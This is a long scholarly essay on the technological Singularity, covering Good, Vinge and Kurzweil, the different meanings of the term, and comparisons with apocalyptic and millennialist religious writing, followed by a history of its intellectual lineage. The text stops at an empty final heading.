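# The Singularity as utopia and as eschatology: the hope for an imminent radical break and how it is assessed

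## What is meant by the Singularity, utopia and eschatology

The technological Singularity is a predicted period in which intelligence greater than human makes technology change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Mathematicians and computer scientists developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in a 2005 book. Some people who expect the Singularity hope it will end illness, poverty and death, while others fear it will end the human race. Scholars of religion have pointed out that long before there were computers, people expected the present age to end and a new world to follow, in which they would have new bodies. The word "Singularity" has been used for several different predictions, and how to assess their likeness to these religious expectations depends a good deal on which prediction is meant.

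### From an obituary to a date

The earliest text usually cited on the Singularity is Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, a mathematician who helped found the theory of computing and died in February 1957. Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. (In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero.) The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, and he does not say when the conversation took place or which of them brought up the word. He does not mention thinking machines.

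Good (1965) proposed a cause for the radical break in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked under Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, opened by stating that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He defined this as a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. The usual word now is superintelligence, which means an intellect that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make,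 provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it, a condition that quotations of the passage often omit.

Most of this argument is hard to fault, but the step from "could design a better machine" to "explosion" is weak, because the argument doesn't establish how much better each machine would be or how long the design work would take. If each round brings a smaller gain than the one before, the process can stall. Good still thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

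The name came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* lists no use of the word in this sense before his short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. There he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, impenetrable from outside. He was worried partly as a science fiction writer. He wrote that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

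Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He saw four routes: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Three of the four depend largely on better hardware, and he based his date mainly on the steady improvement of hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, so Vinge gave a range of dates for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

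Vinge was less certain than his abstract suggests. He wrote that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the machines of 1992 might fall ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Progress in hardware could then level off before producing superhuman intelligence, and the world would get some very powerful computers, a golden age of sorts, and an end of progress. He did not count that as a Singularity. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence," he wrote, and he thought von Neumann had still had ordinary progress in mind. In a 1995 remark to *Wired*, which Elon University has put online, Vinge said, without giving a date, that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is a small leap to smarter ones. That conditional claim could be right even if his dates are badly wrong.

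Kurzweil's version of the Singularity is the most widely known. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his bestseller, Kurzweil (2005) describes a coming period in which technological change is so rapid and its effects so deep that human life is "irreversibly transformed". The six epochs run from the first atoms to a universe full of intelligence. The chapter also presents Ulam's sentence as a direct quotation from von Neumann. Kurzweil attributes the transformation to a long trend he calls the law of accelerating returns, and treats Good's feedback loop as a late stage of that trend. He holds that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, which would multiply it by 1,024 over a century.

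In the questions and answers on the website for *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicts that engineers will have the hardware and software to recreate human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. Machines with access to their own design will then improve themselves in ever shorter cycles, and the Singularity comes when people without enhancements can no longer follow. He sets the date at 2045, and expects the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. According to *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, an article in Nautilus, his newer book gives a slightly looser date, some time in the 2040s, and defines the Singularity as a merger of people with superintelligence.

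### Three claims under one name

By the 2000s the word "Singularity" had so many meanings that even people sympathetic to the idea were complaining. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine. Some are rather far from anything in Vinge. One is the point at which growth begins to slow, and another is a crisis caused by too many connections in the world. Most uses fall into three groups, a grouping Sandberg credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI.

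*Accelerating change* is the claim that technological advances speed up further advances, so each century brings more change than the last. This could be true even if no machine ever became more intelligent than a person. Yudkowsky (2007) describes a strong form of the claim, in which change follows curves smooth enough for forecasters to predict dates from them. Kurzweil's prediction of a Singularity in 2045 depends on this strong form.

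An *intelligence explosion* is Good's loop, in which smarter minds make still smarter minds. Yudkowsky compares the strong form to a nuclear chain reaction. It grows if each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and dies out if the average is below one. An intelligence explosion does not require technology to have been speeding up beforehand. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates a loop that runs through software alone from loops that also need better chip designs or new chip factories.

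A *prediction horizon* is a limit on what people can know about the future, and it need not involve rapid change. Nobody can predict exactly where a much better chess player will move, since anyone who could would play as well. By the same reasoning, the argument goes, nobody can foresee a world run by superhuman minds. A single machine cleverer than everyone would be enough to create such a horizon, even if it could not improve itself. The claim that this future is absolutely unpredictable looks too strong, because a spectator who cannot guess a grandmaster's next move can still guess who will win.

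Superintelligence could also arrive as a surprise without any acceleration. In a scenario Sandberg takes from a sketch by Yudkowsky, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from a very low level. People are poor at telling sub-human levels of intelligence apart, so for a long time the machines seem not to improve. When they then cross the fairly narrow human range, they seem to improve suddenly.

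The three claims are logically separate. In their modest forms they support one another, but in their strong forms, Yudkowsky argues, they tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes both that the future after that point is foreseeable and that the new minds will not speed up the trend. Kurzweil runs into this problem when he borrows Vinge's comparison to a black hole and says it is hard to see past the event horizon, then describes at length what lies beyond it. He replies that physicists also reason about the inside of black holes without having visited one. That is a reasonable defence, but it gives up the strong claim that the future beyond the horizon cannot be foreseen.

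The mathematical name has also caused confusion. Exponential growth, where a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period, never reaches infinity, but hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate rises with size, does so on paper at a finite date. Sandberg notes that many people assume a technological singularity must involve this kind of infinity and dismiss it as unphysical. That objection does not apply to Kurzweil, at least, who writes in *The Six Epochs* that growth rates will remain finite and will only "appear to rupture the fabric of human history", and only to people without enhancements.

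### Improved humans or successors

People who hope for the Singularity disagree about whom it is for. In *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, Krüger (2021) distinguishes two movements that outsiders usually treat as one.

Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Krüger traces the movement to California in the 1960s, and to the futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, the psychedelic campaigner Timothy Leary and Robert Ettinger, who promoted freezing the dead for later revival. Organisations followed, including the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom, David Pearce and Anders Sandberg founded in 1998. Transhumanists have practical concerns such as diets, smart drugs and prosthetics, and their focus is always humankind and what it may become. They hope that humans will make or become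 posthumans, beings with capacities far beyond the human range.

Technological posthumanism is the view that artificial minds will succeed humans as the carriers of evolution. According to Krüger, its four main proponents are the roboticist Hans Moravec, the physicist Frank Tipler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Kurzweil, who wrote from the mid-1980s on without reference to the transhumanists. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec looks forward calmly to a world in which our "artificial progeny" have usurped the human race. He also describes in detail what is now called uploading, the copying of a person's mind from the brain into a computer. In this scheme, human immortality is a welcome side effect, but the machines would go on without it.

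The distinction fits texts from the 1980s and 1990s well, but it fits Kurzweil's work after 2005 less well. He wrote manuals on diet and longevity, which are transhumanist concerns, and in *The Six Epochs* he promises a world "that is still human but that transcends our biological roots". Still, it is worth asking of any Singularity text whether its readers are supposed to live in the new world or make way for it.

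### Utopia and the last things

A utopia is an imagined society much better than the present one. Writers and movements use it as a goal, a criticism of their own society or an object of desire. Thomas More coined the word in 1516 for an island that his narrator had visited. He set this society in another place rather than in the future, so a utopia need not have a date or be a prediction.

Singularity writers have been ambivalent about the label "utopian". Kurzweil calls the coming epoch "neither utopian nor dystopian", although he expects it to overcome pollution and poverty. When an interviewer on the book's website suggests that this sounds utopian, he turns to the danger of engineered viruses. The young Yudkowsky used the word without hesitation, and Krüger quotes him from 1999 on the chance of winning "the Grand Prize, the true Utopia".

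Eschatology is teaching about the end of history and the final state of people and the world. It is the broadest of the religious terms, and much of it does not expect the end soon. Apocalypticism is the narrower belief that a corrupt present age will soon end and a perfect one will replace it. Millennialism is the expectation of a collective, earthly and imminent age of perfection. The word comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in Revelation 20, but scholars also apply it to secular movements.

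Christians have long disagreed about how the thousand years will begin. Premillennialists expect Christ to return before them, after the world has grown worse and catastrophe has come, so that rescue arrives from outside. In Hal Lindsey and Carole Carlson's *The Late Great Planet Earth*, an American bestseller of 1970, for example, Christ takes believers up into the air, seven years of tribulation end in all-out war, and he then comes back to destroy his enemies and rule. Lindsey suggested that all this could happen within about forty years of the founding of Israel in 1948. Postmillennialists expect Christ to return after the thousand years, which human beings bring about by gradual improvement. Many nineteenth-century American Protestants who campaigned against slavery and drunkenness saw their work this way.

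The two expectations lead people to read the news differently. A premillennialist can take a war as a sign that the end is near, while a postmillennialist sees it as a setback.

### Near, fast, irreversible, total

All the Singularity texts, whatever mechanism they favour, share the idea of a radical break, a change after which the past is a poor guide to the future. This idea combines four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

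The break is *near*, within the lifetime of people now living. A forecast that gives a date can turn out to be wrong. Good's date has passed. As of December 2026, Vinge's window has four years left, and Kurzweil's date is nearly two decades away.

The radical break is supposed to be fast once it begins, but Vinge and Kurzweil differ enormously on how fast. Vinge describes the world "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event, whereas Kurzweil leaves some fifteen years between human-level machines and the Singularity. Fifteen years is very quick by the standards of history, but it leaves time to pass laws and hold several elections, which a few days would not.

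It is *irreversible*, in that nobody can go back afterwards. This is easy to confuse with the claim that nobody can prevent it, which Vinge also made. Krüger calls Vinge's version, "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", tautological. That seems unfair, because Vinge argues that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets it first. One may doubt this argument, but it has no bearing on whether the change could be undone.

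The expected break is also *total*. Kurzweil expects it to transform "every institution and aspect of human life, from sexuality to spirituality". Of the four features, this is the hardest to test in advance, and Vinge softened it when he wrote that much of what we value, including knowledge and memory, need never be lost.

A change can have some of these properties without the others. The shift from hunting to farming was almost total and hard to reverse, but in most places it took many generations. A stock market crash is fast but leaves most of life as it was. The full claim requires all four properties, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. Strong evidence that AI is improving quickly does not by itself show that the result will be total.

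### Two questions

Where the expectation comes from and whether it is true are separate questions. Krüger says he is writing cultural history and not evaluating whether the Singularity is feasible, but a sentence or two later he concludes that it "proves to be a cultural rather than a technological idea". His study supports calling it a cultural idea but cannot show that it is not a technological one, since an idea can have a long cultural history and also describe something that engineers will build. Yudkowsky does roughly the opposite when he dismisses talk of "geek religion" as a misreading by people who missed the arguments. They may have missed them, but the arguments do not explain why the hope appeals to those who hold it.

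Historians and scholars of religion study where belief in the Singularity came from. One well-known answer is the secularization thesis, in the version that treats modern ideas of progress as Christian ideas of salvation in worldly form. Judging whether the belief is true requires evidence about machines, growth and the record of forecasters. Anyone who wants to draw conclusions about its truth from its origin needs a debunking argument, an argument that a belief is unjustified because of what caused people to hold it. They would have to show that those causes would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, and a resemblance between two texts does not show that.

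## Comparing the texts: how closely Singularity writing matches apocalyptic writing

Scholars of religion who compare Singularity writing with older apocalyptic writing usually list the features common to one and then look for them in the other. The best-known list comes from Robert Geraci. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found that early Jewish and Christian apocalypses shared alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and a change in human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. In a 2010 book he added a fourth element, a dualistic view of the world, and put it first.

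In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) argues that the popular science he calls "Apocalyptic AI" closely parallels ancient apocalyptic movements in both structure and ideas. His modern texts are mainly four books that Moravec and Kurzweil published between 1988 and 2005. His ancient sources include the Book of Revelation, the letters of Paul and three Jewish works: 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch. The last two come from the decades after Rome destroyed the Jerusalem temple in AD 70, when their writers wanted to know why God had allowed it.

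### Geraci's four features

Dualism in the ancient texts is mostly a division of time. In 4 Ezra, an angel explains that the Most High made two worlds, a present age full of sorrow and a coming age without it. Moravec and Kurzweil instead divide the person into a valuable mind and a body that holds it back. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) holds that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and that "the rest is mere jelly". He starts from the view that mind comes entirely from interacting matter, but he is unusually open about the "clear dualistic implications" of his position, which arise because a pattern that can move from one machine to another has an identity apart from all of them.

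This match is weaker than the shared word makes it seem. Contrasting two ages is different from contrasting software and hardware, and someone could easily do one without the other. Paul's contrast between flesh and spirit is closer to the one between software and hardware, though he still expects people to have bodies.

Alienation is easier to recognise in both groups. Ezra complains that it would be better never to have existed than to live among wickedness and suffer without understanding why. In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil objects that our "version 1.0" bodies are frail and need "cumbersome maintenance rituals", that our neurons are several million times slower than electronic circuits, and that much human thought is "derivative, petty, and circumscribed". Moravec, whom Geraci quotes, thought the worst part of death was the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". All three feel that present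 conditions keep people from what they ought to be, though Ezra is protesting against injustice and the other two are describing the limits of human biology.

Singularity writing matches apocalyptic writing most closely in its promise of a transcendent new world. In Revelation 21, a new heaven and a new earth replace the old ones, and death, mourning and pain are gone. Kurzweil's article *Reinventing humanity* promises a world without hunger, poverty, pollution or illness as we know it. In an excerpt from a later book, published by ThePrint, Geraci argues that an apocalypse needs a new world that removes the basic division of the old one, so Hollywood films that stop at the destruction of the world are eschatological but not apocalyptic. Kurzweil's vision meets this stricter condition, since he expects the Singularity to end the distinctions between human and machine and between physical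 and virtual reality.

Geraci can point to purified bodies in Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, where the dead rise imperishable and the living change in the twinkling of an eye. In 2 Baruch, the righteous take on the splendour of angels and become equal to the stars. The modern counterpart is uploading, which *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) describes as a surgical operation.

The patient lies in an operating room, fully conscious, with the skull numbed. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, mapping the tissue's chemistry and recording the pulses between its neurons. The surgeon then writes a program that imitates this layer and runs it on a computer beside the patient. To test the program, the patient holds down a button that makes electrodes override the nearby neurons with its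 output, so that a simulation replaces a small part of the brain. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the idle tissue and moves a fraction of a millimetre deeper. The surgeon continues until the skull is empty, then lifts out the hand. The old body goes into spasms and dies, and after a moment of quiet and dark the patient opens their eyes in a "shiny new body" of the style, colour and material they chose.

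Moravec made the procedure slow so that the patient never loses consciousness or even a train of thought, because many people would say that a copy of a person is somebody else. In the 1986 version, the surgeon replaces clumps of about a hundred neurons at a time. Moravec also offers less invasive methods. In one, a computer worn like a pair of glasses watches its owner for most of a lifetime, learns to imitate them, and takes over their life when they die. He thinks a faithful copy is exactly as good as the original, so a person is alive as long as one copy is. But if two copies live separately for a year, he considers them two people, and killing either one would be murder.

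After the transfer, the uploaded person can think a thousand times faster, travel between planets as a laser message and keep spare copies in case of accidents. Geraci writes that Moravec and Kurzweil also expect future minds to "resurrect" the dead by simulating them closely enough that the replicas count as the same people. All this clearly resembles 1 Corinthians 15, although Paul's believers need a body to enter the kingdom and uploaded minds can eventually do without one.

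### Kurzweil beside a modern evangelical

In 2012 a theologian compared Kurzweil's book with Lindsey and Carlson's *The Late Great Planet Earth*, which is much closer to it in time and place than the ancient apocalypses are. The theologian asked of both books what will change, what will cause the change, and in what stages it will come.

Both books predict a change in the universe itself, whereas many people who believe in heaven imagine that the dead go somewhere else and leave nature as it was. Lindsey promises believers bodies without ageing or pain, and says that at the very end Christ will take apart the atoms of the galaxy and put them together again as a new heaven and earth. Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread out from Earth and reorganise matter and energy to compute as well as physics allows, until what he calls "dumb" matter has become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence".

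The two books differ greatly on what causes the change. Lindsey attributes it to God and Satan. Human beings have almost no influence on events, and their technology, above all nuclear weapons, makes matters worse. For Kurzweil, human technology brings the change about. His account becomes more like Lindsey's after the Singularity, when superhuman minds do the work and ordinary people become spectators. But people make Kurzweil's godlike intelligence, and it arrives near the end of history, whereas Lindsey's God existed before history began. Part of Kurzweil's account can also be tested, because anyone can measure whether computers are getting faster, while there is no comparable way to check God's plans.

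The likeness is strongest in the stages. Lindsey's countdown runs from the founding of Israel through the rapture (the taking up of believers), the tribulation and Christ's return to a thousand years of peace, a last rebellion and the remaking of the cosmos. Kurzweil has six epochs, and each uses the information processing of the one before to build something new:

1. Physics and chemistry: atoms hold information in their structure.
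2. Biology: DNA stores the results of evolution.
3. Brains: animals store information in patterns of neurons.
4. Technology: people store it in hardware and software.
5. The merger of human intelligence with technology, with which the Singularity begins.
6. The universe "wakes up" as intelligence fills its matter and energy.

In a talk for Big Think, Kurzweil says we are in the advanced stage of the fourth epoch. He says the fifth will require machines equal to us in intelligence, and nanotechnology to put them inside our bodies and brains. So both he and Lindsey expect the great change within about a generation and think they know in advance what stages it will go through.

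The parallel in dates and stages depends on taking Lindsey, rather than Rick Warren, as the representative of evangelical Christianity. The same 2012 comparison also covers Warren, a pastor whose book *The Purpose Driven Life* sold more than thirty million copies. He tells his readers that the details of Christ's return are none of their business and that speculating about the exact timing is futile. But Kurzweil's calm confidence that things will end well is closer to Warren than to Lindsey.

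### Signs of the end and a light too bright to see

Apocalyptic writers tell their readers what signs to look for. In 4 Ezra, the sun will shine at night, blood will drip from wood and a stone will speak. One part of 1 Enoch divides history into ten "weeks", seems to place its own time near the end of the seventh, and puts a new heaven in the tenth. *The Six Epochs* has charts titled "Countdown to Singularity", on which the intervals between great events shrink. The origin of life and the first complex cells are two billion years apart, while the personal computer and the World Wide Web are fourteen years apart.

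Kurzweil also tells a parable about lily pads that double every few days. While they cover less than one per cent of a lake, its owner sees no danger and goes on holiday. He returns a few weeks later to find the lake covered and the fish dead. This is quite like the Gospel warnings about people who ate and drank until the day of the flood. The arithmetic is also correct, since seven doublings are a 128-fold increase, enough to turn 0.8 per cent into the whole lake. A writer who had never read the Bible might well have chosen the same example to explain exponential growth.

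Religious and Singularity writing also both describe a greater mind as beyond the reach of a lesser one. Anselm of Canterbury, an eleventh-century monk and philosopher, wrote in his *Proslogion* that God lives in a light too bright for Anselm's mind to look into. The modern counterpart is Vinge's black hole, though that image is of darkness rather than light. Modern writers again have their own reason for the image, since the argument from chess for a prediction horizon would lead to it without Anselm. Some enthusiasts noticed the religious flavour themselves. Krüger opens his article with a joke definition of the Singularity that begins with the words "The Techno-Rapture".

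### Where the texts differ

The largest difference is that Singularity writing has no final judgment. In Revelation 20, God judges the dead by what they have done, and in 2 Baruch the wicked are transformed too, but for the worse. Moravec's robot surgeon does not ask how the patient has lived. Ancient apocalypses are largely about justice, because their writers wanted God to defeat the people who were making the innocent suffer. Kurzweil wants to overcome slow neurons and disease, neither of which can be guilty of anything.

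Not everyone accepts this difference. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, argues that the new salvation is also selective, since only people with access to the right tools will reach it. This may correctly predict who would get the technology first. But Revelation excludes people because their conduct deserves it, while Thelot does not think that people who cannot afford the technology deserve to be left out.

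The outcome is also less certain in Singularity writing than in Revelation, whose readers know from the start who wins. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that the explosion of machine intelligence might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. Moravec warned in *Mind Children* that superintelligence is not perfection. Kurzweil seems sure of the end but less sure of what happens on the way. He warns that the Singularity will also give people more power to do harm, which leaves its story unfinished, but a few paragraphs later he calls an intelligent cosmos "the ultimate destiny" of the universe.

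Moravec and Lindsey differ on whether people will remain themselves in the future they describe. Moravec thinks that uploaded minds would have to keep changing to compete, and would trade memories and skills until each person was a temporary mixture from a common pool. In the very long run, he writes, the original individual is "always doomed", so he thinks it makes no ultimate difference whether our machines carry on with us or without us. Lindsey, by contrast, assures believers that they will recognise one another in their new bodies.

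Singularity writers often say less about the new world than apocalyptic writers do. Revelation gives the measurements of the New Jerusalem and the materials of its walls and gates. Vinge describes the approach to the Singularity in some detail but says little about what follows, because he argues that people can't predict it. Kurzweil and Moravec say much more about it, which makes their work more useful for Geraci's comparison.

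Singularity writing also differs from apocalyptic writing in genre. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, point out that an apocalypse, strictly speaking, is a written account of a divine revelation. 4 Ezra, for example, attributes its message to an angel, whereas Kurzweil cites fifteen lists of historical milestones as his evidence, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. He may use those lists poorly, but critics can look them up and explain why.

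The modern authors also disagree with one another. Geraci includes the engineer Kevin Warwick in the group but notes that Warwick expects people to become cyborgs, who add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. David Levy, another writer on robots, has some sympathy for Moravec and Kurzweil but doesn't say precisely whether people will upload their minds or become cyborgs. The feature of purified bodies therefore fits Warwick badly and is hard to score for Levy. Krüger similarly distinguishes the physicist Frank Tipler from Moravec and Kurzweil. They extend trends in computing, while Tipler argues backwards from the final state of the universe, which he identifies with God. Tipler wants science to absorb religion, so readers can see the religious content of his work without a scheme for finding it.

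Singularity writing also fits religious patterns other than apocalypse. Zimmerman (2008), in *The singularity*, traces the same authors' ideas to the Christian idea of theosis, that human beings can become God or godlike. Theosis suits Kurzweil's intelligent cosmos at least as well as Geraci's scheme does, and it requires neither alienation nor an imminent end. If two religious patterns fit the same book about equally well, the fit can't show which, if either, its author had in mind. Ali, in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that looking at race and religion together reveals shortcomings in Geraci's account.

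### Scoring three texts

We can test how much the four features tell us by scoring texts on them, including one that ought to fail. Good's 1965 essay and the first chapter of Kurzweil's 2005 book are obvious choices. The control is a forecast about household robots from the first half of Moravec's *After Life*. He expected that by about 2000 it would be possible to build a general-purpose robot with five wheels on telescoping legs and three-fingered hands. It would first work in factories and then become cheaper than a small car. Households would buy programs for it to clean bathrooms, cook gourmet meals or weed the lawn one weed at a time, and after twenty years the industry might be larger than the car industry. This is a forecast of great change from the same essay as the uploading scene, but the religious reading of Moravec rests on the uploading and the thinking universe, not on the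 household robots.

A text gets one point if it states a feature outright and applies it to human beings, half a point if it only hints at it, and nothing otherwise.

| Feature | Intelligence explosion (1965) | Singularity (2005) | Household robots (1989) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dualism | 0: explains thought by the workings of the brain | 1: intelligence set against frail bodies and "dumb" matter | 0: no contrast between mind and body |
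| Alienation | ½: human survival is in doubt | 1: slow, petty thinking in a failing body | 0: some tedious chores |
| Transcendent new world | ½: minds far beyond ours, but no picture of life with them | 1: the whole universe becomes intelligent | 0: a large new industry |
| Purified bodies | 0: none | 1: people escape their biological limits and live as long as they want | 0: new bodies for robots only |
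| Total | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Some of these scores are debatable. Good's essay opens with a claim about human survival that contains a predicament and a rescue, but he doesn't complain about being human, so a strict scorer might give him nothing for alienation. His joke about man building the deus ex machina in his own image earns no points because the scheme counts ideas, not vocabulary. He gets a clear zero for dualism, since he writes that he wants to take more of the magic out of the brain.

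Kurzweil's four out of four is unsurprising, because his book is one of those that Geraci's scheme was meant to describe. It is also a long popular book with room to discuss immortality and the fate of the cosmos, whereas Good wrote a technical paper largely about how brains work. The score does show that Kurzweil promises much of what the apocalypses promised. It can't show whether he got the promises from them, which would take historical evidence, or whether a religious form makes a prediction less credible, which is a philosophical question.

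Good's low score is the more useful result, because he makes the whole argument for an intelligence explosion with almost none of the four features. Those features appear in Moravec and Kurzweil, who add uploading, immortality and the destiny of the universe. So the resemblance to apocalyptic writing mostly concerns the claim that the break is *total*, and much less the claim that it is *fast*, which Good's feedback loop is supposed to explain.

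These results depend on a strict reading of the four criteria, because a loose one would not distinguish a cosmic hope from a household appliance. If any contrast counts as dualism, any dissatisfaction as alienation, any improvement as a new world and any new body as a purified one, then Moravec's household robot scores four out of four, the same as Kurzweil. The split between one company's hardware and another's software would count as dualism, and the dislike of cleaning bathrooms as alienation. A home where nobody has to clean them would count as a new world, and the robot's five-wheeled body as a purified one.

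Some published comparisons are fairly loose. Thelot uses six steps: a soiled present, a prophecy, a tribulation, a threat to human survival, an intervention and a utopia. The intervention may come from a god or from scientists who divert an asteroid, so a sober plan for dealing with a real asteroid would fit most of the steps. Parallels are even easier to find in small details. Lindsey reassures readers with a weight problem that they will be able to eat in their new bodies. According to *The Six Epochs*, the biologist James Watson predicted in 2003 that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight, and Kurzweil answered that it would take only five to ten. Watson's prediction resembles Lindsey's promise, but that does not make him an apocalyptic prophet.

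A fair test would fix the definitions beforehand, draw a large sample of religious and other forecasts, and give them to scorers who did not know the test's purpose. High scores for Singularity texts would be informative if ordinary forecasts rarely scored high. The closest this literature comes to a control group is comparison with other cultures. In Japan, Geraci found plenty of religion around robots, but little of it was apocalyptic. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature but did not promise anyone escape from the body. An abstract from *Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypse*, a 2018 conference held by CenSAMM, a research centre on apocalyptic movements in Bedford, England, reports that ideas like Moravec's and Kurzweil's were effectively absent from India in the late twentieth and early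 twenty-first centuries. This is evidence against the suspicion that anyone who writes about intelligent machines will reproduce Geraci's four features. The abstract adds that India now has a few believers in technological transcendence, and that their number is growing as science fiction and the Internet spread.

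## Tracing the history: did the expectation descend from religious hope?

Singularity writing could resemble religious writing because its authors learned from religious sources. But the two could also be alike because both drew on something older, or because people who fear death tend to imagine the same remedies. To show descent, a historian needs evidence that the later author read, cited or studied the earlier source, and must identify what the author took from it.

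Accusations of hidden borrowing have a long and rather poor record. Ambrose, a fourth-century bishop of Milan, noticed the Stoic philosophers' teaching that the world exists for human beings, and asked where they could have got it if not from scripture. The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg (1983), in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, calls this a trick that early Christian writers used repeatedly. He also retells Pliny's story that Hippocrates invented medicine by copying cures from tablets in temples. An eighteenth-century historian suspected that Hippocrates' enemies had made the story up.

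### Teilhard and Tipler

The clearest case of descent runs from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin to Frank Tipler. Teilhard (1881–1955) was a French Jesuit priest and paleontologist who believed that evolution has a direction. He thought that matter had given rise to life and life to mind, and that human minds were now joining into a single layer of thought around the Earth. He expected them to converge eventually on what he called the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. The Church did not let him publish his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, so it appeared only after his death.

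Tipler took the name "Omega Point", the direction and the identification of the end with God from Teilhard. In 1986 he and the cosmologist John Barrow equated the Omega Point with the final state of a collapsing universe, and in 1994 Tipler published a book on the idea. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, Ćirković's guide to research on the far future of the universe, lists Teilhard's book as a strong inspiration for Tipler's theory. Tipler added the physics himself. He argues that as the universe collapses, the rate of computing in it rises without limit, so the total amount of information processed is infinite.

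Tipler's singularity is cosmic, but he connects it with the technological one. Krüger quotes a 2013 interview in which Tipler says that the final state of the universe requires a singularity in computer science, and that he expects one this century. So a religious idea openly entered the literature on the Singularity through Tipler. It is harder to trace such an idea to Kurzweil. His epochs begin with matter, life and mind, as Teilhard's stages do, and both sequences end with the universe as one mind. But Kurzweil doesn't say where he got his sequence, and anyone who has taken school science would put physics before biology and biology before brains. The shared ending is stronger evidence of a link, though several other sources, including a book by an Irish communist, could have given Kurzweil the idea.

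### Bernal, Haldane and Huxley

That book belongs to a line of British writing that Coenen (2014) traces in *Transhumanism and its Genesis*. It starts with Winwood Reade, who explored Africa and campaigned against Christianity. In *The Martyrdom of Man* (1872), Reade predicted that science would transform the human body and that people would invent immortality and conquer the universe. The novelist H. G. Wells took up Reade's themes. In a 1902 lecture, he argued that nobody born since Darwin's *Origin of Species* had any excuse for thinking of human beings as final. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and his friend, the physicist J. D. Bernal, built on Wells in turn.

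Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) contains much of what Moravec and Kurzweil later promised. He imagined human brains living on in mechanical bodies and wiring themselves together into compound minds, which would settle space and direct the motions of the stars. He called these minds angels and thought they might eventually turn entirely into light. Everyone else would live happily on Earth in what he called a "human zoo", secretly controlled by the scientists who had left.

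Religion played a part in shaping this expectation. Bernal had been an almost fanatical Catholic as a boy, and the title of his book *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* lists the three traditional enemies of the soul. He wrote that even the least religious people keep some idea of a superhuman event that will perfect or destroy the universe, but that people were beginning to see the future as something they would make themselves. Coenen thinks Haldane treated such visions as a substitute religion throughout his life.

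Both men were also trying to weaken the hold of Christianity, which is another reason for the likeness. People who compete with the Church for the same followers have to offer something comparable, so they may well promise eternal life even if they worked out the means entirely from biology.

Ćirković reports that Bernal and Haldane inspired many of the physicists who later wrote about the far future, notably Freeman Dyson, who owned a copy of Haldane's *Daedalus*. Vinge's 1993 paper ends with Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it has outgrown our comprehension. Bernal is therefore connected to Vinge through Dyson, but the closing quotation is the only thing we can see Vinge taking from this line of writers. He got his prediction from trends in hardware and from Good.

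The biologist Julian Huxley, another friend of Haldane's, connects this group with Teilhard. In a 1957 essay, Huxley proposed the word "transhumanism" for the belief that humanity can transcend itself as a whole species. Two years later he wrote the introduction to the English translation of *The Phenomenon of Man*, in which he admired Teilhard's account of evolution but did not accept his views on the supernatural. Present-day transhumanists use Huxley's word in a quite different sense, since he mainly hoped that people would develop abilities they already had.

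### Bacon, Condorcet and Fedorov

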